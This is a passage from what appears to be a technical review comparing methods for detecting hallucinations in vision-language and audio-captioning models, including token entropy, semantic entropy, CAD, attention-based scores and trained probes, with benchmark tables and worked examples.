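| POPE: semantic entropy | 0.711 | 0.751 | 0.673 | 0.702 | 0.709 |
| POPE: CAD | 0.910 | 0.947 | 0.776 | 0.798 | 0.858 |
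| MME: token entropy | 0.511 | 0.549 | 0.529 | 0.669 | 0.564 |
| MME: negative log probability | 0.506 | 0.545 | 0.514 | 0.658 | 0.556 |
| MME: semantic entropy | 0.681 | 0.708 | 0.662 | 0.620 | 0.668 |
| MME: CAD | 0.851 | 0.841 | 0.723 | 0.768 | 0.796 |

On MME, the plain scores were barely better than guessing for three of the four models. On POPE, they ranged from good for Idefics2 to worse than guessing for Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL's wrong answers tended to have lower entropy than its right ones, so keeping only its most confident answers would have raised its error rate. The two plain scores never differed by more than 0.03, while the models differed by as much as 0.40.

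The written evidence may explain part of the weakness. Once a model has written that the image contains a motorcycle, "yes" is almost certain to follow, even if there is none. The uncertainty arose earlier, while the model was generating the description.

Semantic entropy took ten times the computation of token entropy but did not always detect hallucinations better. It did much better for LLaVA-v1.6 and Qwen2-VL, but worse for DeepSeek-VL2 on both POPE and MME and for Idefics2 on POPE. All four models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so the AUROCs may not carry over to newer models.

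Suppose a model is wrong on 15% of its answers and abstains on the 20% with the most suspicious scores. If the scores of correct and wrong answers again follow bell curves of equal width, an average AUROC of 0.638 (token entropy on POPE) would lower the error rate among the remaining answers to 12.5%. Semantic entropy, at 0.709, would lower it to about 11%, and CAD, at 0.858, to about 7%. Abstaining on a random 20% would leave it at 15%.

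### Conflict between strong pieces of evidence

The network's internal features may contain some of the information missing from the plain scores. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict*, treat the features in the network's last layers as separate pieces of evidence about the next word. Each piece supports a set of words with some strength between 0 and 1, and the remainder is left uncommitted. Dempster's rule, a method for combining evidence, measures the conflict between pieces by multiplying the strengths of those that support incompatible sets and adding up the products.

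If one feature supports "bowl" and another supports "stove", each with strength 0.9, the conflict is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If both strengths are 0.1, the conflict is 0.01. The softmax probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, so entropy, maximum probability and margin cannot distinguish strong evidence for both words from weak evidence for both, but conflict can.

Huang and colleagues tested conflict on PRE-HAL, their own set of questions about objects, scenes and relations, with three models. On questions that required reasoning about relations, LLaVA-v1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 hallucinated about half the time, and the newer mPLUG-Owl3 about 20% of the time. Huang and colleagues report that conflict improved AUROC by 4%, 10% and 7% on the three models. They describe this in the abstract as an average improvement over five uncertainty scores, but in the introduction as an improvement over the best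 existing methods of this type, which would be a much stronger result.

### How semantic entropy works

A researcher can build the candidate set by sampling answers from the model itself. *HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) tested three scores that use such a set on 451 questions about radiology images (VQA-RAD) and 500 about gut endoscopy images (KvasirVQA-x1). For each question, the model gave one answer at temperature 0.1 and several more at temperature 1.

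The next step is to group answers with the same meaning. Gautam and colleagues tried two methods. The first used a language-inference model to judge each pair of answers, as Kuan and colleagues did. The second used a network to turn each answer into a vector, then grouped answers whose vectors were similar enough. They chose the similarity threshold to maximise AUROC on labelled data, which gave the second method an advantage the first lacked.

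Suppose a model answers "polyp" five times, "a polyp is visible" twice and "ulcer" three times. Counting each wording separately gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 and an entropy of 1.03 nats. Grouping the two polyp answers gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and an entropy of 0.61 nats.

The usual formula weights each answer by its probability, adds up the weights in each group and divides by the total. Gautam and colleagues use the average log-probability per token for the weights, to correct for length. But their formula, as written, then applies a softmax to the group totals instead of dividing by their sum. With equally likely answers, totals of 7 and 3 become 0.98 and 0.02 instead of 0.7 and 0.3, and the entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.09.

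Applying a softmax to the group counts, instead of dividing them by their sum, can change which question looks more doubtful. Suppose the ten answers to one question fall into groups of 6 and 4, and the ten answers to another fall into groups of 7, 1, 1 and 1. Dividing by the sum gives entropies of 0.67 and 0.94, so the second question looks more doubtful. The softmax gives entropies of 0.37 and 0.05, so the first question looks more doubtful. With the softmax, semantic entropy depends mainly on the gap between the two largest groups, so it behaves more like a margin.

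RadFlag, the simplest of the three scores, is the share of high-temperature answers that fall outside the low-temperature answer's group. In the polyp example, it is 0.3 if the low-temperature answer was "polyp". When the low-temperature answer belongs to the largest group, RadFlag equals one minus the maximum probability over meanings, estimated by counting. Comparing RadFlag with semantic entropy is therefore close to comparing maximum probability with entropy on sampled candidates.

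The scores use ten high-temperature answers to the clean image, and the third score, vision-amplified semantic entropy (VASE), uses ten more to distorted versions of the image. The table gives each score's mean AUROC over 48 combinations of model, prompt, grouping method and input to the grouping step.

| Score | Radiology questions | Endoscopy questions |
|---|---|---|
| RadFlag | 0.699 | 0.716 |
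| Semantic entropy | 0.705 | 0.723 |
| VASE | 0.716 | 0.738 |

Semantic entropy beats RadFlag by less than 0.01 on both datasets, and Gautam and colleagues treat differences of 0.01 to 0.02 as possible noise. RadFlag is also at a disadvantage because it can take only 11 values with ten samples, which leaves many questions tied. Semantic entropy can separate some of them because it also uses the likelihoods. The choice between entropy and maximum probability made little difference, as with the classifiers in the previous section.

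The choice of model mattered far more. On the endoscopy questions with the default prompt, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.866 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.629 for Med-Gemma when the inference model alone grouped the answers. AUROCs were generally lower when Gautam and colleagues asked for one full sentence instead of a short phrase, but the prompt also changes the answers and therefore which ones are wrong.

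Another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, labelled each answer by comparing it with the correct one. The AUROCs therefore measure how well the methods detect answers that it labelled medically wrong. The study did not test token entropy or maximum probability from a single answer, so it provides no evidence that sampling is worth the extra computation.

### How many answers to sample

With a single high-temperature answer, semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.50, because one answer forms one group with a probability of 1 and the entropy is therefore zero for every question. RadFlag was somewhat useful, with an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.68 depending on the prompt, because it checks whether that answer differs from the low-temperature one. VASE reached 0.59 to 0.75 with one answer to the clean image and one to a distorted image.

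Gautam and colleagues varied the number of samples only for Qwen2.5-VL on the radiology questions. All the scores improved quickly up to about 10 samples, and most gains beyond 10 to 15 samples were no more than 0.01 to 0.02.

With ten samples, semantic entropy needs 10 generations, RadFlag needs 11, and VASE needs 20. Grouping all 21 answers with the inference model adds up to 420 comparisons, one for each ordered pair. VASE outperformed semantic entropy by only 0.011 on the radiology questions and 0.015 on the endoscopy questions, which is about what semantic entropy might gain from ten more samples. A fair comparison would use the same number of generations for both.

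### Distorting the image

VASE is meant to reduce the influence of the language prior. Gautam and colleagues rotated, shifted and rescaled each image slightly, changed its colours and added noise. They then computed one set of group probabilities from answers to the clean image and another from answers to the distorted images. VASE adds the difference between the two sets to the clean probabilities, applies a softmax and takes the entropy:

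VASE = entropy of softmax(clean + α(clean − distorted))

Gautam and colleagues set α to 1. The table shows the effect when the model assigns probabilities of 0.9 to "polyp" and 0.1 to "ulcer" for the clean image.

| Probabilities for distorted images | After adding the difference | After the softmax | VASE (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.69 and 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.3 and −0.3 | 0.83 and 0.17 | 0.45 |
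| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.7 and −0.7 | 0.92 and 0.08 | 0.29 |

The answer that stays the same when the image is distorted gets the most suspicious score. This makes sense if the concern is reliance on the language prior, because such an answer may never have depended on the image. But Gautam and colleagues explain hallucination as instability, and they expect a reliable model to keep its answers when the image changes slightly. If they are right, the rows should be in the opposite order.

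The formula does penalise instability when distortion produces an entirely new answer. If every answer to the clean and distorted images is "polyp", there is only one group and VASE is zero. If half of the answers to the distorted images are "ulcer", a second group appears and VASE rises to 0.37. A low score can mean that the answer never changed or that it changed a great deal.

The results are mixed, which fits this ambiguity. On the radiology questions, VASE raised the AUROC for Med-Gemma from 0.700 to 0.762 when the inference model grouped short-phrase answers together with their questions. With the default prompt and the same grouping, VASE lowered the AUROC for LLaVA-Med from 0.753 to 0.725.

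### Removing the image

Removing the image is a more direct test of the language prior. In the green banana example, the model gave "yellow" a probability of 0.95 from the text alone and 0.83 with the photograph. On another question, the text might favour neither of two answers, and the image might raise one of them from 0.50 to 0.83. Entropy, maximum probability and margin are the same in both cases, but the log probability with the image minus the log probability without it is −0.14 for "yellow" and +0.51 for the other answer. The negative value means that the photograph made the model's answer less likely.

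CAD, the method of Xiong and colleagues, includes a difference of this kind, but removes the image only after the model has described its evidence. They call the difference inferential conflict:

log p(answer | image and written evidence) − log p(answer | written evidence alone)

In this setting, a large positive value is a warning sign, because the written evidence should already contain everything relevant in the image, leaving the image little to add. In one example, the question was whether a photograph of a cyclist contained a motorcycle. Idefics2 wrote that a motorcycle was parked in the image and then answered "No". The answer was right, so a test of final answers would miss the invented motorcycle. If "No" had a probability of 0.60 with the image and 0.02 without it (numbers chosen for illustration), the conflict would be log 30, or about 3.4.

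If Idefics2 had answered "Yes", in line with its false evidence, the probability might have been 0.99 with or without the image, and the conflict would have been zero. Inferential conflict therefore detects answers that contradict the written evidence but can miss a hallucination that appears in both the evidence and the answer. It is also a poor measure of the language prior, because the model wrote the evidence while the image was present. Measuring the prior would require removing the image before the model writes anything.

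CAD combines this difference with two entropies. The first is the entropy over "yes" and "no" at the final answer. The second is computed at each token of the written evidence, from how probability splits between a list of words that express facts and a list of words that express uncertainty. CAD then measures how unusual the three numbers are compared with those of correctly answered questions.

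For Idefics2 on POPE, entropy, maximum probability and top-two margin each had an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78 alone, and together they reached 0.947. Part of the gain may come from how CAD combines them. A threshold on entropy can flag only high values, but CAD can flag any unusual combination, including unusually low entropy. That matters for a model like Qwen2-VL, whose wrong answers had lower token entropy than its right ones.

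Unlike the plain scores, CAD needs questions with known answers to learn what normal values look like. For Idefics2, its AUROC stayed above 0.91 even when 30% of the supposedly normal examples were hallucinations. Many hallucinations from Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL2 had the same three values as correct answers. Xiong and colleagues call these hallucinations "confident lies", and CAD's AUROC for the two models stayed below 0.80 on both benchmarks.

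They also tested the entropy of the written evidence on its own, using 1,000 COCO captions labelled with CHAIR. Hallucinated captions had higher entropy on all four models, with p-values far below 0.001. But with 1,000 captions, even a small difference can produce a p-value that low. If half the captions were hallucinated and their average entropy were a quarter of a standard deviation higher, the p-value would be about 0.0001, but the AUROC would be only 0.57.

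## Experiments on the words of generated image captions

A caption usually goes wrong at a particular word, so most studies of captions compute the scores at that word. When the model reaches "bowl" in the kitchen caption, the candidate set is its whole vocabulary, and the scores measure how certain the model was of the next token, not how certain it was that the object is in the picture. Suppose the kitchen also contains a chair and a table, and after "beside a" the model gives "stove" 0.35, "chair" 0.35, "table" 0.25 and "bowl" 0.05. The maximum probability is low, the margin is zero and the entropy is 1.23 nats, so all three scores would flag the word as a likely hallucination, even though 95% of the probability is on objects that the caption could truthfully mention.

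### Early evidence, 2021 to 2024

*On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (Xiao and Wang, 2021) found that hallucination was more likely when uncertainty was higher, both in image captioning models and in systems that describe tables of data. The paper also split uncertainty into an epistemic part, which comes from what a model has failed to learn, and an aleatoric part, which comes from variety in what people would write.

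Comparing several trained models separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. If one model gives "bowl" a probability of 0.9 and "stove" 0.1, and another gives the reverse, the averaged probabilities are 0.5 each, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. Each model's own entropy is 0.33, which is the aleatoric part. The remaining 0.37 is epistemic, because it comes from the models' disagreement. If both models give 0.5 to each word, the total is again 0.69, but all of it is aleatoric. Xiao and Wang found that epistemic uncertainty indicated hallucination better than the aleatoric part or the total. The kitchen example suggests why, since aleatoric uncertainty can arise when several objects in the image would each be correct as the next word. The later studies in this section all use the entropy of a single model, which mixes the two parts.

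In *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness*, Petryk, Whitehead and colleagues (2023) chose between captions by feeding each one to a captioning model with the image and pooling the model's confidence in the caption's tokens. A version that learned to estimate confidence from labelled data cut the rate of hallucinated objects on MSCOCO by a relative 30%. Choosing between captions of one image is easier than detection, because a detector must also rank captions of different images, some of which are much harder to describe.

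Li and colleagues tested how well token probability and entropy detect hallucinated sentences in 500 image descriptions, which LLaVA-v1.5-7b wrote and annotators labelled sentence by sentence. They compared these measures with two other kinds of method. Consistency methods sample further descriptions and check whether they contradict the sentence. A trained probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to recognise errors from the model's hidden states, the intermediate vectors that the network computes. The table gives AUPRC with hallucinated sentences as the positive class. The other two models in the table were given LLaVA-v1.5-7b's descriptions and computed their own probabilities for them.

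| Score | LLaVA-v1.5-7b (the writer) | LLaVA-v1.6-vicuna-7b | LLaVA-v1.6-vicuna-13b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| Token probability, averaged | 0.424 | 0.509 | 0.534 |
| Token probability, worst token | 0.419 | 0.462 | 0.452 |
| Entropy, averaged | 0.372 | 0.484 | 0.500 |
| Entropy, worst token | 0.359 | 0.509 | 0.503 |
| Consistency, by language inference | 0.508 | 0.509 | 0.626 |
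| Trained probe | 0.639 | 0.657 | 0.692 |

For the model that wrote the text, entropy was barely better than chance and probability only a little better. The newer models detected its errors more easily than it did, probably because a model that has just written "bowl" had already given the word a fairly high probability, while another model may give it a low one.

Li and colleagues also compared the model's scores on its own text and on M-HalDetect, a set of expert-labeled captions from another source, and concluded that the methods are insensitive to the source of the text. The comparison is weak because the images and labels also differed. Worst-token probability scored 0.062 above chance on the model's own text and 0.028 above chance on M-HalDetect, while averaged probability rose slightly, from 0.066 to 0.079 above chance.

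Li and colleagues found a larger gap between averaged probability and entropy on yes/no questions. On POPE, averaged probability had an AUPRC between 0.77 and 0.97, while entropy stayed between 0.48 and 0.52, with chance at 0.49. But this was not a fair test of entropy, because they used teacher forcing, under which entropy is the same for the right and the wrong answer to a question.

### Token scores against internal signals

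The most detailed recent comparison is by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*. They had six open models describe 5,000 MSCOCO photographs in detail and labelled the object words with CHAIR. They scored each object only at the first token of its first mention. The models used greedy decoding, so the negative log probability of the written token ranks words exactly as maximum probability does.

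Chen and colleagues set these two plain scores against five that read a model's internal signals:

- Internal confidence converts the hidden vector of each image patch into word probabilities and takes the highest probability that any patch gives to the object.
- Contextual Lens measures how similar the word's hidden vector is to the most similar image patch.
- GLSim combines similarity to the best-matching patches with similarity to the end of the prompt.
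- SVAR adds up the attention, the weight that the network places on earlier tokens, that goes from the word to the image.
- PAS adds up the attention that goes from the word to the part of the caption already written.

They also included a baseline that uses neither the image nor the network: how far into the caption the object's name appears.

| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InstructBLIP-7B | Qwen3VL-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | Mean AUROC, six models | Mean AUPRC, six models |
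|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.724 | 0.811 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.703 | 0.410 |
| Entropy | 0.734 | 0.825 | 0.685 | 0.673 | 0.719 | 0.422 |
| Internal confidence | 0.786 | 0.881 | 0.691 | 0.698 | 0.762 | 0.481 |
| Contextual Lens | 0.793 | 0.867 | 0.674 | 0.539 | 0.732 | 0.434 |
| GLSim | 0.835 | 0.863 | 0.647 | 0.802 | 0.795 | 0.493 |
| SVAR | 0.811 | 0.887 | 0.793 | 0.762 | 0.813 | 0.504 |
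| PAS | 0.840 | 0.891 | 0.771 | 0.749 | 0.812 | 0.487 |
| Position in the caption | 0.834 | 0.885 | 0.739 | 0.722 | 0.797 | 0.455 |

Hallucinated objects are the positive class, and the chance level for the mean AUPRC is 0.214. Entropy and maximum probability are clearly related to hallucination, but token position, counted from the start of the caption, gives a higher AUROC than either on all six models. Entropy has a slightly higher AUPRC than position on Qwen3VL and Gemma-4.

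Entropy had a higher AUROC than maximum probability on every model. It was also higher on a second set of photographs, with a different prompt and on two newer models, though the lead was never more than 0.026. Sarkar and Das found the opposite order over their candidate sets. Maximum probability is the best possible score only when the probabilities are accurate and exactly one candidate is right, and neither condition holds for the next word of a caption.

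The second set of photographs came from Objects365, which has labels for more kinds of object than MSCOCO. Entropy's mean AUROC fell to 0.644 on this set, and on Qwen3VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4 it was between 0.57 and 0.58, not much better than guessing. The internal scores fell too, but the best of them still generally beat entropy. SVAR had the best average on MSCOCO, while GLSim had the best on Objects365.

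Internal scores are not always better. On Qwen3VL, GLSim and Contextual Lens did worse than entropy, and on Gemma-4 Contextual Lens was close to guessing. Four of the five methods have settings, such as which layer to read. For models that the original papers had not covered, Chen and colleagues chose these settings using 500 labelled training images, whereas entropy and maximum probability were not tuned this way.

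### Attention entropy, and an AUPRC near 0.88

Song and colleagues combine an attention score with an entropy that measures how a model's attention spreads over the image, rather than how its probability spreads over the vocabulary. A segmentation network labels each part of the photograph, for example as dog, floor or stove. At each object word, they add up the attention on each kind of region and compute the normalised entropy of these shares. The detection score is the total attention on the image multiplied by one minus this entropy, averaged over the middle layers and all attention heads (the parallel units in a layer that each distribute attention separately).

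Suppose 30% of a head's attention goes to the kitchen photograph when the model writes "dog", and that attention is split 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 between the dog, floor and stove. The normalised entropy is 0.58, so the score is 0.3 × (1 − 0.58) = 0.13. If the split for "bowl" is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the normalised entropy is 0.99 and the score is close to zero, which marks the word as suspicious.

Song and colleagues tested this score on LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of 1,000 COCO photographs. Its AUROC was 0.766 on the 7B model and 0.757 on the 13B model, compared with 0.749 and 0.747 for the strongest baseline, VAR, which is another attention method. They plotted entropy, maximum probability, top-two margin and energy as curves without giving separate figures in the text, but all four must have scored below VAR. Chen and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.734 and 0.736 for entropy on the same two models, so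 attention entropy may improve on ordinary entropy by only a few hundredths. Chen and colleagues did not test the margin, so how it compares with entropy on caption words remains unknown.

The chance level for AUPRC is high here because the positive class is real objects, which are far more common than hallucinated ones. This makes the AUPRCs of 0.882 and 0.889 look much more impressive than the AUROCs. Song and colleagues do not report the share of real objects in this test, but in a separate experiment with greedy decoding, 13.6% of the 7B model's object mentions and 11.7% of the 13B model's were hallucinated. With that mix, chance would be 0.864 and 0.883, only slightly below the reported values.

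The mix of real and hallucinated objects in the detection test was probably different. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, the reported pairs of AUROC and AUPRC imply that a little over 70% of the objects were real. Counting each object once per caption could explain the difference, because captions tend to mention real objects repeatedly. Chen and colleagues, who counted only first mentions, found that 75% of the 7B model's objects were real.

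### How much position explains

Hallucinations are more common late in a caption, so a score that simply rises with position will appear to detect them. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because models mention large, obvious objects first and small or doubtful ones later, and because the objects already mentioned lead a model to infer others that are not there.

Attention scores are prone to this because each head distributes a fixed total of attention over everything before the current word. As the caption gets longer, more caption tokens receive some of that attention, so the image's share tends to shrink whether or not the next object is in the image.

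To separate position from meaning, Chen and colleagues took object words in the fifth or a later sentence of a caption and deleted every complete sentence before them. In a second version, they replaced those sentences with bland ones of similar length, such as a remark that the composition is balanced. Both versions remove the earlier content, but only deletion moves the word forward. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the change in position accounted for about 98% of the resulting fall in PAS, 93% for SVAR, 67% for GLSim and 20% for Contextual Lens. The scores depended less on position in newer models.

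The plain scores moved the other way or stayed the same. Without the earlier sentences, an object word tended to look more suspicious. An informative context makes the next word easier to predict, so words late in a caption tend to look less suspicious than they would without that context. This makes entropy and maximum probability less effective as detectors, since late words are hallucinated most often.

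Position stops being useful when the caption's order changes. When Chen and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, as a description for a blind user might, hallucinations appeared much earlier. SVAR and PAS fell to near chance, and position did no better than entropy and maximum probability. Internal confidence, Contextual Lens and GLSim then ranked above the attention scores. The effect was smaller on Qwen3VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4.

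Song and colleagues do not include position as a baseline. Half of their score is the total attention on the image, which is what SVAR measures, so some of its AUROC of 0.766 may come from position.

### Errors from the text and errors from the image

According to the section on theory, the plain scores should miss hallucinations caused by a strong language prior. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing each photograph with a blank grey image while keeping the caption. If the model still predicted the hallucinated object, they classed the error as language-based. If the prediction changed, they classed it as image-sensitive, a group that includes objects the model misperceived.

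On language-based errors, every internal score beat both entropy and maximum probability, by between 0.12 and 0.24 in AUPRC on LLaVA-1.5-13B. On image-sensitive errors, entropy and maximum probability matched the best internal score and beat some of the others by up to 0.11. On Qwen3VL and InternVL2, they beat all five internal scores on these errors.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the scores depend on the photograph by computing every score with the grey image but keeping the labels from the real one. The accuracy of entropy, maximum probability and internal confidence fell to about chance, as expected if these scores draw on the picture. The accuracy of SVAR and PAS hardly changed on the two LLaVA models and InstructBLIP, so on those models they flagged objects largely independently of what the photograph showed. SVAR did lose accuracy on Qwen3VL and Gemma-4.

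The plain scores and the internal scores miss different errors, so combining them should help. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which weights and combines the scores, on captions of 5,000 labelled images. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position alone had an AUPRC of 0.51. Adding all the internal scores raised the AUPRC to 0.66, and adding entropy and maximum probability as well raised it to 0.71, with an AUROC of 0.89.

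Suppose LLaVA-1.5-13B mentions 1,000 objects, of which 228 are hallucinated, the rate in this study. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an entropy threshold that catches half of the hallucinations also flags about 144 real objects, so 44% of its flags are correct. The combined detector would catch as many hallucinations but flag only about 32 real objects, so 78% of its flags would be correct. Adding the plain scores helped less on most other models, and they could add little on Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B.

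### Trained detectors and a conflict over the baselines

Wang and colleagues trained a detector on attention alone. For each object word, they measured how each attention head divides its attention among the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the caption so far. They compared this division with the head's average on faithful words and used the deviations of all heads as inputs to a logistic regression. With three numbers per head, the 1,024 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B give 3,072 inputs.

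This detector had an AUROC of 0.929 on captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B generated for about 2,000 COCO photographs. *MetaToken* and a linear probe on the last hidden state each scored 0.884, and VIB-Probe, a much larger network, scored 0.910. Token probability and entropy scored 0.486 and 0.482, no better than guessing.

The last two figures conflict with the results of Chen and colleagues. Both studies used COCO photographs, labelled objects as CHAIR does, and had five models in common.

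| Model | Token probability, Wang and colleagues | Token probability, Chen and colleagues | Entropy, Wang and colleagues | Entropy, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.486 | 0.724 | 0.482 | 0.734 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.502 | 0.722 | 0.497 | 0.736 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.564 | 0.811 | 0.566 | 0.825 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.467 | 0.665 | 0.499 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.544 | 0.682 | 0.556 | 0.708 |

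The gap is between 0.14 and 0.26 in every case, which is far too large to come from the choice of photographs when there are thousands of them. Neither paper explains the gap, but it could have several causes.

The choice of token can affect the score, because the later pieces of a word can be nearly certain even when the first was not, as with "skateboard" earlier. Chen and colleagues score the first piece. Wang and colleagues say they score the content tokens of interest, but do not specify which piece.

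Repeated mentions could also affect the results. Once a caption has mentioned a bowl that isn't in the image, a later mention of "the bowl" is easy to predict, and the model may give the word a probability of 0.95. Counting every mention therefore adds confident hallucinations, although it also adds confident mentions of real objects. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring only the first mention, reasoning that a user wants to know whether the object is there at all.

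The two groups seem to have labelled different sets of words. On Qwen3-VL, the entropy baseline of Wang and colleagues was at chance, so its AUPRC of 0.09 implies a hallucination rate of roughly 9%, compared with 20.8% in the study by Chen and colleagues. Part of the difference could come from how words were matched to objects. Chen and colleagues found that newer models often write "orange" to mean the colour, but CHAIR counts it as the fruit, so they removed the word from their main results. They also used a language model to filter out other words that did not refer to objects in the image, such as "phone" in "phone number". This filter removed 10% to 15% of the labelled words for some models but did not change the order of the methods.

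Sampling is an unlikely explanation. Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with captions sampled at a temperature of 1, using three random seeds, and found the same trends as with greedy decoding.

Their figures for the plain scores deserve more weight, because they specify which token and which mention they score and the results were above chance on both datasets and every model. But the AUROCs near 0.5 suggest that a seemingly small choice in the set-up can reduce detection to near chance.

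The token probability baseline of Wang and colleagues was also near chance on M-HalDetect, with AUROCs from 0.46 to 0.51. Experts labelled whole spans of text in this dataset. If an annotator marks "beside a blue ceramic bowl" as false, words such as "beside" may also count as hallucinated, even though there is no reason to expect the model to be uncertain about them.

### What the trained detectors learn

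The difference in AUROC, 0.929 against 0.486, probably overstates the advantage of Wang and colleagues' detector over the plain scores. They matched words by position when they studied how attention changes during hallucination, but they did not compare the finished detector with a baseline that uses only position. The share of attention that goes to the caption so far, which is closely related to PAS, reached an AUROC of 0.912 on its own, averaged over six models. In Chen and colleagues' study, a word's position divided by caption length had an AUROC of 0.847 on LLaVA-1.5-7B. If the two sets of words are comparable, Wang and colleagues' detector improved on that rule by about 0.08.

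In the paper's own ablations on COCO captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaging attention over the heads in each layer gave an AUROC of 0.827, and keeping the heads separate raised it to 0.926. Subtracting each head's average on faithful words, the idea behind the method, left the AUROC at 0.926. The gain came from letting the regression give each head its own weight, which requires labelled examples.

A small number of labels can be enough. On POPE, with LLaVA-1.5-7B, training on 50 faithful and 50 hallucinated answers gave an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.969 for the full training set of about 2,400 of each. Wang and colleagues did not repeat this test on captions, where annotators have to check every object and the errors are more varied. Li and colleagues found that a probe trained on one version of POPE did about as well on their other datasets as probes trained on each, which is encouraging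 for users without labels of their own.

Their probe uses the hidden state at the end of a statement, so it can miss errors earlier in the sentence. Changing "red apple" to "red orange" early in a sentence, for example, had a negligible effect on that state. A word-level score would not have this weakness. Blurring the images made the probe, token probability and the consistency method much less effective.

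### Newer models and closed models

None of these studies tests a 2026 frontier model. Their newest models, Qwen3.5-9B, InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, are small and open. Chen and colleagues chose small models because they had limited computing power, and they note that frontier models may hallucinate at different rates. The plain scores were weaker on the more recent models tested. Entropy had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.83 on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, but 0.66 to 0.71 on the other five. With so few models, the effect of model age is hard to separate from the effects of architecture and caption length.

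Internal signals are a good option for someone running an open model. SVAR and GLSim require no additional run of the model, and their mean AUROC was 0.08 to 0.09 higher than that of entropy. A combination trained on some labelled captions does better still. A user who cannot collect labels has less reason to trust internal signals, because the best layers and the best method vary from model to model, and attention scores can fail when the prompt changes the order of the caption.

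Users of a closed model cannot access its hidden states or attention, but they can run the finished caption through a second, open model. In Li and colleagues' experiment, which used only token probabilities, LLaVA-v1.6 detected errors in LLaVA-v1.5's descriptions better than LLaVA-v1.5 itself did. Chen and colleagues tried the same arrangement with Contextual Lens and GLSim on four models, and found that the results depended more on the second model than on the one that generated the caption. Neither study used captions from a closed model. The method is reference-free only in the wider sense, and it measures the second model's uncertainty, so it would miss a hallucinated object to which both models assign high probability.

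## Experiments on audio captions and audio questions

A model has more reasons to be uncertain about sound than about images, even when it is right, because sounds add up to a single signal while objects in a photograph mostly occupy separate places. If a ten-second clip contains rain, a barking dog and a man talking, a caption can begin with any of them. Its first word can therefore look doubtful even though every likely choice is true, as with the several objects in the kitchen.

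The source of a sound is often hard to name, too. Mahfuz, Guo and Visser (2024), in *Resource-Efficient Reference-Free Evaluation of Audio Captions*, asked three people to describe each of 80,000 clips. For what appears to be one clip, the three described screeching metal, an operating machine and a buzzing electric device. For another, one listener wrote that birds were "tweeting and chirping" and another wrote "singing and whistling". A model trained on such captions should spread its probability over several sources and verbs, as with "couch" and "sofa", and so appear uncertain even when its caption is correct.

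Lee, Jung and Lee (2026), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Multi-Event Audio Grounding in Audio LLMs*, measured the effect of overlapping sounds. They extracted about 145,000 sound events, such as a dog barking, from human captions of 71,000 clips. About three quarters of the clips contained more than one event. They asked four models yes/no questions about events that were present or absent. As the number of events in a clip rose from one to five, the share of present sounds that the models recognised fell by about 29 percentage points, and the share of absent sounds that they reported hearing rose by about 8.

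Confidence in correct answers fell as clips became more crowded, while confidence in wrong answers showed no consistent trend. With only "yes" and "no" as candidates, this holds for entropy, maximum probability and margin. Correct and wrong answers about crowded clips are therefore closer in confidence, which should make errors harder to detect among those clips. But crowded clips also produce more errors, so a score that only identified crowded clips would detect errors better than chance in a mixed collection. Lee and colleagues do not report AUROCs, so the size of either effect is unknown.

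Audio Flamingo 3 reported between 3.4% and 21.0% of the absent events as present, depending on which of twelve question wordings it received. A threshold chosen with one wording may therefore fail with another.

### Confidence in whole captions

Mahfuz and colleagues wanted a confidence score for small devices, such as a security system that might mistake a woodpecker for gunfire. They tested one captioning model on 957 clips from AudioCaps and 1,045 from Clotho, a collection of longer environmental recordings. Their simplest score was the mean probability of the caption's tokens. They also tried the geometric mean, and versions of both that counted only nouns, verbs and adjectives. Another score was the similarity between recording and caption, measured with CLAP. For the last score, they sampled seven captions, grouped those that CLAP rated as similar, and calculated the semantic entropy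 across the groups, capping it at 1. The score was one minus that entropy.

They compared these scores with five measures of correctness, which all require a human-written caption. CIDEr measures shared phrases and gives rare ones more weight, SPICE compares the objects and relations in the two captions, and FENSE uses a language model to compare their meaning. The other two are the CLAP similarity of the two captions and a rating by GPT-4. The Brier score in the table is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, so lower is better.

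| Confidence score, AudioCaps | CIDEr | SPICE | FENSE | CLAP, caption to caption | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Mean token probability, after temperature scaling | 0.200 | 0.014 | 0.041 | 0.008 | 0.075 |
| Geometric mean | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Geometric mean, nouns, verbs and adjectives | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
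| CLAP, recording to caption | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Inverse semantic entropy | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

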